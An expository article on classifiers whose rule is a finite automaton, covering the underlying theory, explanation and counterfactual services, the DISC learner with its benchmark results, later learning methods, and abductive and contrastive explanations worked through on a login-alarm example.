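# What a user can do with a classifier built on an automaton: explanation, counterfactual queries, property checking and editing by hand

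## Classifiers whose rule is an automaton, and what a user can ask of them

Sequence classification assigns a label to a sequence of observations. Examples include a website deciding from the order of login attempts whether to raise an alarm, and software in a neonatal intensive care unit trying to recognise sepsis early from an infant's recorded data. *Interpretable Sequence Classification via Discrete Optimization* (Shvo, Li and colleagues, 2020) lists both kinds of application, along with malware and fraud detection.

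Neural networks classify sequences well, but people can rarely tell by inspecting one why a given sequence got its label. Other classifiers use a rule that can be written down in full: a finite automaton, a regular expression or a formula of temporal logic. As early as 1959, Rabin and Scott's *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* presented automata as "instruments for classifying finite tapes". It described an automaton as a black box with a typewriter keyboard. Someone types in a sequence and presses a button, and a light shows "yes" or "no". Inside the box is a finite table. A program can search this table to settle questions about infinitely many sequences in finite time, so a user who has the table isn't limited to testing sequences one at a time.

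### Traces, automata and a login monitor

A *symbol* is one observed event, an *alphabet* is the finite set of possible symbols, and a *trace* (also called a *word*) is a finite sequence of symbols. For example, a login monitor for a single user account could have an alphabet of three symbols: *f* for a failed login, *s* for a successful one and *r* for a password reset. The trace *sffs* records a success, two failures and another success. The monitor should raise an alarm after two failed logins in a row.

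A *deterministic finite automaton*, or DFA, can carry out this rule. It has a finite set of states, with one initial state and a subset of accepting states, and a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol. To classify a trace, the automaton starts in the initial state and follows the transition for each symbol in turn. It accepts the trace if the last state is accepting and rejects it otherwise. The login monitor needs three states.

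| State | What it stands for | On *f* | On *s* | On *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (initial) | no alarm, and the last event was not a failure | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | no alarm, and the last event was a failure | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (accepting) | two failures in a row have occurred | 2 | 2 | 2 |

On *sfs* the monitor passes through states 0, 0, 1, 0 and rejects, so it raises no alarm. On *sffs* it passes through 0, 0, 1, 2, 2 and accepts.

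State 2 is *absorbing*, meaning that all its transitions lead back to it, so once this monitor raises the alarm, its "yes" is final. A "no" is provisional, because the alarm always remains possible from states 0 and 1. Shvo and colleagues also use absorbing states for early classification. Their automata give a verdict after every observation, and each has one accepting and one rejecting absorbing state. Once the trace reaches either of these states, the verdict cannot change.

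### The same rule as an expression or a formula

A *language* is a set of traces, and it is *regular* if some finite automaton accepts exactly the traces in it. The traces with two failures in a row form a regular language, but those with as many failures as successes do not, because an automaton would need a separate state for every possible lead of one count over the other, and the lead has no upper limit. Rabin and Scott prove this for a similar set, the tapes with a single 1 between two equally long blocks of zeros. The limit matters in practice, since Shvo and colleagues report that their classifiers perform poorly when the right answer depends on counting occurrences.

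A *regular expression* describes a language by combining single symbols using choice (written as a bar), concatenation, and repetition zero or more times (written as a star). The login monitor's language is `(f|s|r)*ff(f|s|r)*`, which means "anything, then two failures, then anything". The logician Stephen Kleene proved that regular expressions and finite automata describe the same languages, a result that Rabin and Scott rederive.

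Linear temporal logic over finite traces, or LTLf, is closer to English. A formula combines statements about the event at the current position using "and", "or", "not" and a few temporal operators, and a trace satisfies the formula if it is true at the first position. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) defines LTLf with "next" and "until" as the basic temporal operators. "A until B" is true at a position if B is true there or at some later position, and A is true at every position before that, starting from the current one. "Eventually A" abbreviates "true until A", and "always A" means that "not A" is never true from the current position onward.

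| Formula | A trace satisfies it if | True of | False of |
|---|---|---|---|
| next *f* | it has a second symbol, and that symbol is *f* | *sf* | *s* |
| eventually *r* | *r* occurs somewhere | *fsr* | *fs* |
| always not *f* | *f* never occurs | *sr* | *sf* |
| (not *s*) until *r* | *r* occurs, and no *s* comes before the first *r* | *ffr* | *fsr* |

The login monitor's rule is "eventually (*f* and next *f*)".

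People go wrong with such formulas at the end of the trace. "Next" is false at the last position whatever follows it in the formula, because there is no next event. Someone who wants to say "no two failures in a row" might write "always (if *f*, then next not *f*)", but this formula is false of *sf*, where the failure comes last. The logic has a second operator, "weak next", which avoids this problem because it is true at the last position. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that "always eventually *s*" requires infinitely many successes over infinite traces, but over finite traces it requires only that the last event be *s*. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), a method for turning requirements in ordinary language into temporal formulas, notes in its background that formulas over infinite traces compile to Büchi automata, which run on infinite sequences, while LTLf formulas compile to DFAs.

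For every LTLf formula, there is a DFA that accepts a non-empty trace if and only if the trace satisfies the formula, a result that *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) takes from De Giacomo and Vardi. A user can therefore ask about a formula any question that a program can answer for an automaton. Some automata have no equivalent LTLf formula. For example, a two-state DFA can accept exactly the traces of even length, which De Giacomo and Vardi list among the properties that no LTLf formula expresses.

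### Operations on automata

The lecture notes *Automata theory* (Esparza, 2020) treat automata as data structures for sets, like hash tables. An automaton represents a set of traces, usually an infinite one, and a few procedures operate on such sets. Explanations, counterfactual edits, property checks and changes to a rule are all applications of these procedures.

**Complement.** Making states 0 and 1 accepting and state 2 rejecting gives an automaton for the traces that the login monitor rejects. This exchange works because a DFA has exactly one run for each trace. Some definitions, including the one in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026), let a DFA lack a transition for some pairs of state and symbol. Complementing such a DFA may require an extra state for the missing transitions to lead to. A *nondeterministic*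 automaton may have several next states for the same state and symbol, and it accepts a trace if at least one run ends in an accepting state. One trace can have both an accepting and a rejecting run, so the automaton would still accept it after the exchange. Converting the automaton to a DFA first solves this, but can turn *n* states into 2ⁿ.

**Intersection and union.** A *product automaton* runs two automata side by side. Its states are pairs, and each symbol updates both halves. Suppose the second automaton has two states, "no reset yet" and "reset seen", and the second state is accepting and absorbing. Its product with the login monitor has 3 × 2 = 6 states. For the intersection, only the pair (2, reset seen) accepts, so the product accepts the traces that contain both an alarm and a reset, such as *ffr* and *rff*. For the union, the transitions stay the same and every pair with at least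 one accepting half accepts. Rabin and Scott prove that complements, intersections and unions of regular languages are also regular, so a finite automaton can represent any rule a user builds by combining regular rules in these ways.

The **emptiness test** checks whether an automaton accepts any trace. It follows transitions from the initial state, looking for an accepting state. A breadth-first search also returns a shortest accepted trace. Rabin and Scott prove that such a trace has fewer symbols than the automaton has states. A trace of *n* symbols passes through *n* + 1 states, counting the initial one, so if *n* is at least the number of states, the run visits some state twice. Removing the symbols between the two visits leaves a shorter trace that ends in the same state, so the original was not a shortest accepted trace. For the login monitor the bound is two symbols, and the shortest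 accepted trace, *ff*, has two.

**Inclusion and equality.** Checking whether one automaton accepts every trace that another accepts is an emptiness question. The program searches the product of the two for a reachable pair of states in which the first automaton accepts and the second does not. For example, the claim that every trace with an alarm contains a password reset is false, because *ff* reaches the pair (2, no reset yet). Here *ff* is the *witness*, a concrete trace for which the claim fails. To check that every trace with an alarm contains at least two failures overall, the program uses a second automaton with three states that counts failures up to two. The search reaches six of the nine pairs, and none of them combines an alarm with a count below two, so the claim holds for traces of any length.

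Equality can be checked the same way, by searching for a pair of states of which exactly one accepts. Rabin and Scott show that if two automata differ, they differ on some trace shorter than the product of their numbers of states. Esparza gives a tighter bound of *n*₁ + *n*₂ − 2 symbols, so if an automaton with three states differs from one with two, they differ on some trace of at most three symbols.

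**Minimisation.** Two traces are equivalent for a classifier if every continuation leads to the same verdict after either of them. Rabin and Scott, who credit the logician Anil Nerode, show that the number of equivalence classes is the least number of states a DFA for the language can have. The login monitor has three classes. The traces *s* and *fs* belong together, since any continuation leads to the same verdict after both. The trace *f* is in another class, because one more failure after it raises the alarm, and *ff* is in a third. If an engineer had drawn a separate state for "the last event was a reset", it would behave exactly like state 0, and minimisation would merge the two. Esparza describes an algorithm by John Hopcroft that minimises a DFA with *n* states in time proportional to *n* log *n*.

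All these questions are *decidable*, which means that an algorithm always stops with the right answer. Rabin and Scott show that this soon fails for stronger machines, since no algorithm can decide even emptiness for automata that move back and forth on two tapes. Decidable questions can still take a long time to answer. The product of two DFAs with m and n states has at most mn states, but inclusion between nondeterministic automata is PSPACE-complete, and no known method for PSPACE-complete problems avoids exponential time in the worst case. De Giacomo and Vardi report the same complexity for deciding whether one LTLf formula implies another, so a short formula can be convenient to write but slow to check.

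### The four services

With these operations a program can offer a user four services, which Shvo and colleagues name together:

- *Explanation* identifies the events in a trace that settled its label. In *sffs* they are the second and third, since any trace of four events with failures in those places raises the alarm.
- A *counterfactual query* asks for the cheapest edits that would have produced the other label; for *sffs* one edit is enough, for instance deleting a failure to obtain *sfs*.
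- *Property checking* establishes whether the classifier obeys a stated condition on every possible trace, and returns a witness if it does not.
- *Editing by hand* changes the rule itself, often by forming the product with an automaton for an extra condition, such as "raise the alarm only if the trace also contains a reset".

Explanation and counterfactual queries concern one trace, while property checking and editing concern the whole rule. A user can also study the whole rule by looking at the automaton. This provides a *global* explanation, which describes how the classifier treats all traces, whereas a *local* explanation covers only one. The transition table of the login monitor is a global explanation. *Interpreting Finite Automata for Sequential Data* (Hammerschmidt, Lin and colleagues, 2016) gives four reasons why automata are readable: they can be drawn as states and arrows, a person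 can follow their computation step by step, they can generate sample traces, and they have a well-studied theory that many engineers already know from system design. One of the paper's cases is a printer controller whose state machine other researchers had learned from the software's behaviour. People who inspected the graph found deadlocks that were hard to see in the raw data, and their inspection helped uncover bugs unknown to the developers. Hammerschmidt and colleagues add that what counts as an interpretation depends on what the user wants from it.

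A local explanation explains one decision. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. An *abductive explanation* shows why the input got its class, by giving a minimal set of features that guarantees the class if they stay unchanged. A *contrastive explanation* shows why the input did not get a different class, by giving a minimal set of features that could be changed to produce one. The features of a trace are its positions. For the alarm on *sffs*, the abductive explanation is positions 2 and 3 together, and either position alone is a contrastive explanation.

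Cuartas Granada and colleagues argue that local explanations are useful even when the automaton is readable and anyone can follow a trace's path through the graph. The path presents every event as a cause, relevant or not. For the trace *sffs*, the path 0, 0, 1, 2, 2 gives the two successes the same standing as the two failures, although the successes made no difference. The automaton can also be far larger than the explanation. They prove that for some families of languages every DFA has at least 2ⁿ states, while explaining any single decision takes at most a fixed number of positions. For example, a DFA for the rule "the tenth event from the end was a failed login" must distinguish every pattern of failures among the last ten events. It therefore needs 1,024 states, too many for anyone to read, yet a single position explains each alarm.

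Local explanations have the opposite weakness, because each covers only one trace. The explanation of *sffs* does not explain why *ffss* also raises the alarm, since *ffss* has no failure in third position. A user who collects explanations one trace at a time may never work out the rule.

### Where the rule comes from

An expert may write the automaton by hand, as in text search or network packet inspection. A program may also learn it, either from labelled traces, as in the work of Shvo and colleagues, or by imitating another model, typically a neural network. An automaton learned by imitation is called a *surrogate automaton*. The algorithms for the four services are the same in each case, but their answers are exact only for the automaton they run on, not for a model it imitates.

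Even the login monitor depends on code outside its automaton to turn each line of the server's log into *f*, *s* or *r*. If that code records a timeout as a failed login, the alarm is wrong even though every proof about the automaton remains valid. In the system of Shvo and colleagues, the extra step comes after the automata. The system learns one automaton for each label, and because several may accept the same trace or all may reject it, a probabilistic calculation combines their outputs into a final label. An exact explanation of why the automaton for one malware family rejected a trace therefore does not fully explain why the system chose another family. The gap between the automaton and the classifier as a whole is widest with a surrogate, since a property that holds for every trace the automaton accepts can fail for the network on any trace where the two disagree.

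## DISC, a 2021 system that classifies behaviour with learned automata

Shvo and colleagues presented their classifier, DISC (Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Sequence Classification), at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2021. From labelled traces, such as logs of system calls marked with the malware family that produced them, DISC learns one automaton per label, which should accept the traces with that label and reject all others. It then combines the automata's outputs into one label. The researchers also compared DISC's accuracy with that of a neural network and of much larger automata, so their results give an idea of how much accuracy a user loses by choosing an automaton small enough to read.

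### Learning one automaton

The learner first merges the training traces into a *prefix tree*. The tree has one node for each beginning of a training trace, and traces that begin alike share nodes. Suppose the engineers of the login monitor had only three examples: *ff*, which should raise an alarm, and *fs* and *s*, which should not. The prefix tree has five nodes, for the empty trace, *f*, *s*, *ff* and *fs*. Each node stores the numbers of positive and negative traces that pass through it. The node *f* has one of each, since *ff* and *fs* pass through it.

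DISC counts the errors in an automaton's verdicts at every node. If the automaton accepts at a node, the error is the number of negative traces through it, and if it rejects, the number of positive ones. The login monitor has a total error of 2 on this tree, because it rejects the empty trace and *f*, which can both still be extended to *ff*. An automaton that reaches the right verdict sooner makes fewer errors, so DISC favours early classification. The error alone may not identify the intended rule, because a two-state automaton that accepts whenever the last event was a failure also has an error of 2 here. In practice, DISC divides each trace's contribution by its length so that long traces don't dominate.

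To find the automaton, DISC uses *mixed integer linear programming*, a general method for minimising a linear function under linear constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers. The *Technical Appendix* to the paper gives the full model. One group of variables, x, records the automaton's state at each node of the tree. Another group, δ, records the transition table, with a 1 for each transition that exists and a 0 for each that does not. The constraints put the root in the initial state and allow exactly one state per node and one next state for each state and symbol. A further constraint makes the two groups agree:

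x(parent, p) + x(child, q) − 1 ≤ δ(p, symbol, q)

The left side equals 1 only if the automaton is in state p at a node and in state q at the node's child. In that case the table must contain the transition from p to q on the symbol that leads from the node to the child.

The user caps the number of states, and two of them are absorbing, one accepting and one rejecting. Within these limits, the solver minimises a sum of three terms:

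error + a × (table entries that lead to a different state) + b × (tree nodes outside the absorbing states)

Four of the nine entries in the login monitor's table lead to a different state. Penalising such entries produces automata that ignore most symbols, so a stray event in a noisy log rarely affects them. The last term rewards an automaton for reaching a final decision early. Shvo and colleagues found that the penalty and the reward together made the automata significantly more accurate on new traces. An automaton that decides early also ignores the rest of the trace. In an example in the appendix, a five-state automaton for the malware family DroidDream permanently rejects a trace at the sixth system call, in a dataset whose traces average 206 calls.

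A solver for such programs finds the best solution if it has enough time. The researchers allowed 15 minutes per automaton, so the automata they tested may not have been optimal. They capped the automata at five states for two datasets and ten for the other four. For most datasets they chose the transition penalty by trying eleven values and checking the resulting automata on traces held out from training. The number of constraints grows with the number of nodes times the square of the number of states. Because traces share nodes, there are fewer constraints, and DISC could handle datasets of nearly 100,000 events.

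### Guessing where someone is going

Shvo and colleagues illustrate the result with an agent walking through a building. It starts at office A, office B or the exit E, and its goal is another of these places, the coffee machine K or one of two restrooms. It may cross three hallways, H1, H2 and H3, and always takes a shortest path, choosing at random if there are several. From B to the coffee machine, it passes through either B, H1, K or B, H2, H1, K. The classifier observes one location at a time and has to guess the goal. From the set of all valid traces, DISC learned this automaton for the goal K:

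| State | On A or B | On E | On H1 | On H2 | On H3 | On K | On a restroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (initial) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 (rejecting, absorbing) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 (accepting, absorbing) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The automaton passes through states 0, 0, 3, 0, 2 on the sequence B, H2, H1, K. It outputs "no" after each of the first three locations and "yes" after the fourth. It correctly classifies every shortest path and some detours, such as B, H3, H2, H1, K.

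The rule relies on the agents in the training data always taking a shortest path. On the trace B, H2, K the automaton ends in state 3 and rejects, even though the agent is at the coffee machine. Both shortest paths from B to the coffee machine go through H1, so no training trace contradicted this part of the table. A user can find such a gap by reading the table, whereas someone testing a neural network would have to think of trying that trace.

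This automaton recognises the goal only when the agent reaches it. The automaton for the exit E can recognise its goal earlier. It accepts as soon as it reads H3, unless the agent started at E, because a shortest path from A or B goes through H3 only if it leads to the exit.

### Accuracy on six datasets

In three of the datasets, the task is to recognise a person's or agent's goal. Crystal Island consists of logs from an educational game in which school students investigate an illness on an island. ALFRED contains plans that planning software produced for household tasks in a simulated home. MIT-AR contains two weeks of daily activities recorded by sensors on drawers, refrigerators and other objects in a real home. In the other three datasets, the task is to recognise what kind of program produced a trace. One contains replays of scripted players in the strategy game StarCraft. BootCompleted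 and BatteryLow contain system calls that Android malware made in response to an event on the phone.

The neural network was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network that reads a sequence one element at a time and updates a vector of numbers after each one. The researchers describe LSTMs as the state of the art for such tasks, but theirs was small, with two layers of at most 50 units. A third method, DFA-FT, represents earlier work that fits automata as closely as possible to the training data. The table gives the percentage of complete traces that each method classified correctly, averaged over 30 runs, and the average number of states per automaton over 20 runs.

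| Dataset | Traces | Average length | DISC | LSTM | DFA-FT | States, DISC | States, DFA-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal Island | 893 | 52.9 | 78 | 87 | 46 | 3.9 | 166.6 |
| StarCraft | 3,872 | 14.8 | 43 | 44 | 38 | 8.8 | 170.4 |
| ALFRED | 2,520 | 7.5 | 99 | 99 | 94 | 5.1 | 26.8 |
| MIT-AR | 283 | 9.3 | 57 | 56 | 36 | 3.0 | 18.3 |
| BootCompleted | 477 | 206.0 | 59 | 65 | 69 | 9.7 | 321.3 |
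| BatteryLow | 283 | 216.2 | 60 | 70 | 73 | 8.9 | 325.1 |

Shvo and colleagues call DISC's performance comparable to the LSTM's. The two are within a point of each other on the three datasets with short traces, but DISC is 6 to 10 points behind on the three with long traces. The best result on MIT-AR, 66%, came from a model that counts how often each event occurs and ignores the order. MIT-AR has 283 traces for 14 activities, which may be too little data to learn much from the order of events.

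DFA-FT overfitted noisy data such as Crystal Island and did badly on it, but it beat every other method on both malware sets, using automata with more than 30 times as many states as DISC's. The paper describes DISC's automata as orders of magnitude smaller. Its appendix says "generally an order of magnitude", which is closer to the averages in the table, where DFA-FT's automata have about 5 to 43 times as many states. On BatteryLow, a user who chooses DISC over DFA-FT gets an automaton of about nine states instead of 325 but loses 13 points of accuracy.

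Size may not be the only reason for that loss. DFA-FT gives each prefix of a training trace its own state until the traces that share the prefix either all have the label or all lack it. Each state stores the proportion of training traces passing through it that have the label, and DFA-FT predicts the label whose automaton gives the highest proportion. It therefore compares graded scores, while a DISC automaton gives only a yes or a no. The researchers take DFA-FT's success as a sign that automata suit some real tasks well. They did not test a small automaton with graded scores, which would have separated the effect of size from the effect of scoring.

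They also tested how well the classifiers decide when to stop waiting for more evidence and answer. A correct label after *t* events earned 1 − *t*/40 points, or nothing from the fortieth event on. Each classifier used its confidence to choose when to answer. DISC averaged 0.840 points on ALFRED, 0.337 on StarCraft and 0.203 on BootCompleted, just below the LSTM's 0.855, 0.341 and 0.218. The test was easier than real use because this choice could take into account the classifier's confidence at every later point.

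### Several automata, one label

DISC chooses one label using Bayes' rule, which combines how common each label is (its *prior*) with how well it fits the automata's outputs.

The calculation rests on two assumptions. Once the true label is known, the verdicts of the automata are independent of each other. And the chance that an automaton accepts depends only on whether the trace has that automaton's label, so an automaton for one malware family is equally likely to accept a trace from any of the other families by mistake. Bayes' rule then gives each label a product with one factor per automaton. These products differ only in a few factors, and dividing out what they have in common leaves a short formula for the score of a label *c*:

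prior of *c* × P(verdict of *c*'s automaton, if the label is *c*) / P(verdict of *c*'s automaton, if it is not)

DISC estimates the probabilities from held-out traces and scales the scores to add up to 1. The second assumption is doubtful for families that behave alike, since the automaton for one will probably accept traces from its close relatives more often than from the rest. Shvo and colleagues, in their 2020 preprint, considered relaxing this assumption and also taking into account the number of events so far. They decided against both because DISC would have had to estimate many more probabilities from little data.

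Because of this step, no single automaton determines the final label. Suppose two labels, A and B, are equally common. A's automaton accepts 60% of the traces labelled A and 5% of the others. B's automaton accepts 90% of the traces labelled B and 30% of the others.

| A's automaton | B's automaton | Score of A | Score of B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accepts | accepts | 0.60 / 0.05 = 12 | 0.90 / 0.30 = 3 | A |
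| accepts | rejects | 12 | 0.10 / 0.70 ≈ 0.14 | A |
| rejects | accepts | 0.40 / 0.95 ≈ 0.42 | 3 | B |
| rejects | rejects | 0.42 | 0.14 | A |

In the last row, both automata reject the trace, but it gets label A. A's automaton wrongly rejects 40% of A's traces, while B's wrongly rejects only 10% of B's, so the two rejections are weak evidence against A and strong evidence against B. Explaining either rejection shows the user which events led to it, but not why the classifier chose A.

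The other services have the same difficulty. Suppose that A's automaton accepts a trace, B's rejects it, and the user asks for the smallest edit that would make B's automaton accept. That edit may still leave the label at A, with a score of 12 against 3. The sentences DISC generates for such edits refer only to what "the binary classifier" would have accepted, so they don't imply that the label would change. Property checks can also mislead. Even if a program proves that A's automaton accepts only traces containing a password reset, the system can still give label A to a trace without one when both automata reject it. If a user adds a condition to A's automaton by hand, some acceptances turn into rejections, but the label remains A wherever B's automaton also rejects. The edit also makes the 60% and 5% out of date, so someone has to estimate them again.

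In principle, a user can apply the services to the final label. Once the probabilities are fixed, the label depends only on which automata accept the trace, so the traces with a given label form a regular language. In the example, a trace gets label B exactly when B's automaton accepts it and A's rejects it, and a product of the two automata recognises these traces. But the product grows quickly with the number of labels. With ALFRED's seven labels and about five states per automaton, it could have up to 5⁷ = 78,125 states. Shvo and colleagues define their services for a single automaton and do not build this product.

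The paper describes one setting that avoids this problem, a simulated kitchen where an agent pursues several of seven goals at once, such as making toast and coffee. A trace can therefore have several correct labels. DISC drops the Bayesian step in this setting and returns every label whose automaton accepts the trace, with accuracy similar to the LSTM's. Explaining an automaton's output then also explains the label.

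### What a small automaton cannot express

DISC assumes that a finite automaton can recognise the traces of each label. The researchers acknowledge that this is not always true, for example when a task requires counting or a large or unbounded memory.

The cap on states makes these limits much tighter than the theory requires. With a cap of five, two states are absorbing, which leaves three to track the trace. These can stand for zero, one and two failed logins, with the third failure leading to the accepting state. The automaton can therefore express "at least three failures" but not "at least four". With a cap of ten, it can count to eight. Combined conditions also use up states. The rule "two failures in a row, and a reset somewhere" needs six, because the automaton has to track progress on both parts at once, so an automaton capped at five cannot express it. On the malware sets, ten states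 gave better results than five, but larger automata take longer to learn and may be harder to interpret.

DISC also needs a finite alphabet. The researchers leave real-valued and multi-dimensional observations to future work, so a user with heart-rate readings, for example, would first have to divide them into categories such as "low" and "high". The user has to tune the transition penalty too, because the right value depends on how noisy the data are.

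Shvo and colleagues do not test in the paper whether the services help anyone. They write that the services' effectiveness depends on the user, the domain and the task, and leave a detailed study "to a separate paper".

### Later learners

Researchers have since relaxed several of DISC's requirements, including the need for labelled traces. *Interpretable Anomaly Detection via Discrete Optimization* (Lutz, Wittbold and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that learns an automaton from unlabelled traces. The user supplies only a lower and an upper bound on the number of anomalies, and the program looks for the smallest automaton that accepts a number of traces within those bounds. The idea is that a simple rule is more likely to separate unusual traces from normal ones than to mix them. Deciding whether an automaton of a given size meets the bounds is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is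 fast in every case, but on the ALFRED data the program took less than 0.2 seconds per task.

Automata with two states were enough for all seven tasks. The F1 score, which is 1 for a detector that finds every anomaly without false alarms, was 1.00 for three of the tasks and between 0.46 and 0.77 for the other four. The bounds used were within a percentage point of the true share of anomalies, and the scores were not robust when Lutz and colleagues loosened them. They also tried several penalties meant to make automata easier to read, for example by favouring transitions that stay in the same state. Different penalties produced automata that disagreed about some traces, so choosing a penalty for readability can change the classifier's decisions.

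*DeepDFA* (Umili and Capobianco, 2024) replaces the solver with gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. Its model starts as a *probabilistic automaton*, in which each pair of state and symbol leads to every state with some probability. Training adjusts the probabilities to fit the labels, while a "temperature" setting gradually pushes them towards 0 or 1. The result is an ordinary DFA, which the program then minimises. Because the trained network and the automaton are the same object, they cannot behave differently, as a network and its surrogate automaton can.

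DeepDFA recovered random automata of up to 30 states with at least 99.9% accuracy on average. An exact solver ran out of memory at 30 states. With wrong labels on 1% of the training traces, the solver failed even on random automata of 10 states, while DeepDFA's average accuracy stayed between 93.6% and 99.6%. However, the noise made DeepDFA learn some oversized automata, averaging 37 states for one group of 10-state targets. All the training data came from known automata with two or three symbols, so a suitable automaton always existed. Neither Umili and Capobianco nor Lutz and colleagues tried the malware datasets, so their results don't show whether a small automaton could match DFA-FT there.

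DISC takes its negative examples for one label from the traces of the other labels, so a user with only one kind of trace has none. *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025) covers this case, as negative examples are often hard to obtain. In *Classifying Words with 3-sort Automata*, Jastrząb, Lardeux and Monfroy (2024) consider a plain yes or no too strict when a sample has at most a few hundred words. They learn nondeterministic automata with accepting, rejecting and inconclusive states and apply them to peptides, some of which are dangerous. A user can change the weights so that the classifier rejects more of the dangerous peptides, along with some harmless ones.

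An automaton can also be smaller if it does not have to classify every trace correctly. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026) gives the example of an online store that crashes when a customer adds an item to the cart twice and then removes it. An automaton that accepts exactly the inputs leading to the crash needs 20 states, most of them to track logins and other things unrelated to the bug. When the learner was allowed to ignore some inputs, it found a much simpler automaton that describes just the bug. For numeric data, researchers study *symbolic automata*, whose transitions carry conditions such as "the value is above 100" instead of single symbols. *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (2026) examines how to learn them from labelled examples, and what a sample must contain for a learner to identify the correct language.

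The most recent of these studies, *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), builds automata from the logs of language models that use software tools for tasks such as fixing bugs or serving customers. The method merges all points in the logs that follow the same action, so the automaton tracks only the last action and has one state per action, plus an initial state. On twelve datasets, it produced automata with 7 to 43 states in at most 110 milliseconds.

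Acceptance by the automaton does not separate failed runs from successful ones, because Cho and colleagues build it from both kinds of run and all its states accept. They tried to predict failure from how much of each run the automaton could follow. The AUROC, the probability that a failed run ranks above a successful one, was about 0.50, no better than chance. They then computed statistics for each state, such as how often a run visits it and how surprising its next steps are, and passed them to a separate classifier made of many decision trees. This raised the AUROC to as much as 0.94. Because the trees now classify the runs, the four services on the automaton are not enough to explain the result.

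The researchers also tried a simpler monitor that stays closer to the automaton. It flags a run based on how much the run loops and how many different states it visits. On a set of bug-fixing runs, the monitor reached an F1 score of 0.904 using about the first third of each run. Flagging every run would have scored slightly higher, at 0.914, because 84.3% of the runs failed.

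## Why an automaton accepted or rejected a given sequence

When an automaton alone decides the label, a user can follow a trace's path to the verdict, but the path mixes relevant events with irrelevant ones and may not reveal the shortest explanation. In an example by Cuartas Granada and colleagues, a six-state automaton accepts the word *bbbbb*. The first two symbols lead to an accepting state that the run never leaves, so someone reading the path would name them as the reason. Keeping those two symbols does guarantee acceptance, but so does keeping only the third, because the automaton accepts every five-symbol word with a *b* in the middle. The path doesn't show this, because the run has already reached the accepting state before the third symbol.

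Paths through decision trees have a similar fault. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) notes that a "direct reason", which lists the tests along the path, can contain redundant features, while a "sufficient reason" contains none.

On *fff*, the login monitor passes through states 0, 1, 2, 2 and raises the alarm at the second failure. Judging by this path, the first two failures are the reason, but the last two would also have been enough. The path shows which event set off the alarm, but a user who wants to know which events are enough for an alarm needs a different explanation. *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (Frenkel and Rutman Moshe, 2026) illustrates the difference with a standard example about causation. Suzy and Billy both throw a rock at a bottle, and Suzy's hits it first. Her throw is the actual cause of the breakage, but either throw alone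 is a sufficient reason for it.

### Abductive and contrastive explanations

A set of positions in a trace of *n* symbols is *sufficient* if every trace of *n* symbols that agrees with it at those positions gets the same label. An abductive explanation (AXp) is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any position is removed. A contrastive explanation (CXp) is a minimal set of positions where changes can produce a different label. If the classifier has more than two labels, an AXp still guarantees the original label, and the different label in the definition of a CXp can be any of the others.

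For the alarm on *fff*, a user can check every choice by hand. A question mark stands for any symbol.

| Positions kept | Pattern | Does every match raise the alarm? | Positions free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *f*?? | no, *fss* does not | 2, 3 |
| 2 | ?*f*? | no, *sfs* does not | 1, 3 |
| 3 | ??*f* | no, *ssf* does not | 1, 2 |
| 1, 2 | *ff*? | yes | 3 |
| 1, 3 | *f*?*f* | no, *fsf* does not | 2 |
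| 2, 3 | ?*ff* | yes | 1 |

The AXps are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. In every row with a "no", changing the free positions can prevent the alarm. Of these free sets, {2, 3} and {1, 2} are not minimal, because changing position 2 alone is enough. That leaves {2} and {1, 3} as the CXps.

The AXps and the CXps can each be computed from the other. A *hitting set* of a family of sets shares at least one position with every set in the family, and it is minimal if removing any one of its positions would make it stop being a hitting set. The AXps {1, 2} and {2, 3} are the minimal hitting sets of the CXps {2} and {1, 3}, and vice versa.

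This *hitting-set duality* holds for every trace and every classifier. If the kept positions include none of the positions in some CXp, that whole CXp is free to change and the label can flip. Conversely, if the kept positions do not guarantee the label, some change to the free positions flips it, so the free positions contain a CXp. A set of positions is therefore sufficient exactly when it contains at least one position from every CXp, and the AXps are the minimal such sets. By the same argument, the CXps are the minimal sets that contain at least one position from every AXp.

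*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) derived the duality from the study of contradictory sets of constraints, where the same relation holds between the minimal sets of constraints that conflict and the minimal sets whose removal ends all conflict. The duality implies that a position belongs to some AXp if and only if it belongs to some CXp, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states.

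A position can also belong to no explanation. On *sfs* the login monitor raises no alarm, and the only AXp is {1, 3}, because successes at both ends rule out two failures in a row whatever the middle symbol is. The CXps are {1} and {3}. The failure at position 2 is in neither kind of explanation, although the path shows that it moves the monitor to state 1.

### What may take the place of a freed symbol

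So far, a free position could hold any single symbol, so the trace kept its length. Cuartas Granada and colleagues also define explanations in which a freed symbol may become any non-empty string, or any string including the empty one. The choice of definition can completely change the explanation.

| A freed symbol may become | AXps for the alarm on *fff* | AXps for the lack of an alarm on *sfs* |
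|---|---|---|
| any one symbol | {1, 2} and {2, 3} | {1, 3} |
| any non-empty string | {1, 2} and {2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} |
| any string | {1, 2} and {2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} |

The explanations of the alarm stay the same, since two neighbouring failures are enough however long the rest of the trace becomes. The explanations for *sfs* change because a single free position could now hold *ff*. The user has to keep the whole trace to rule out an alarm, both here and for every other trace on which this monitor raises no alarm, so these explanations are correct but useless.

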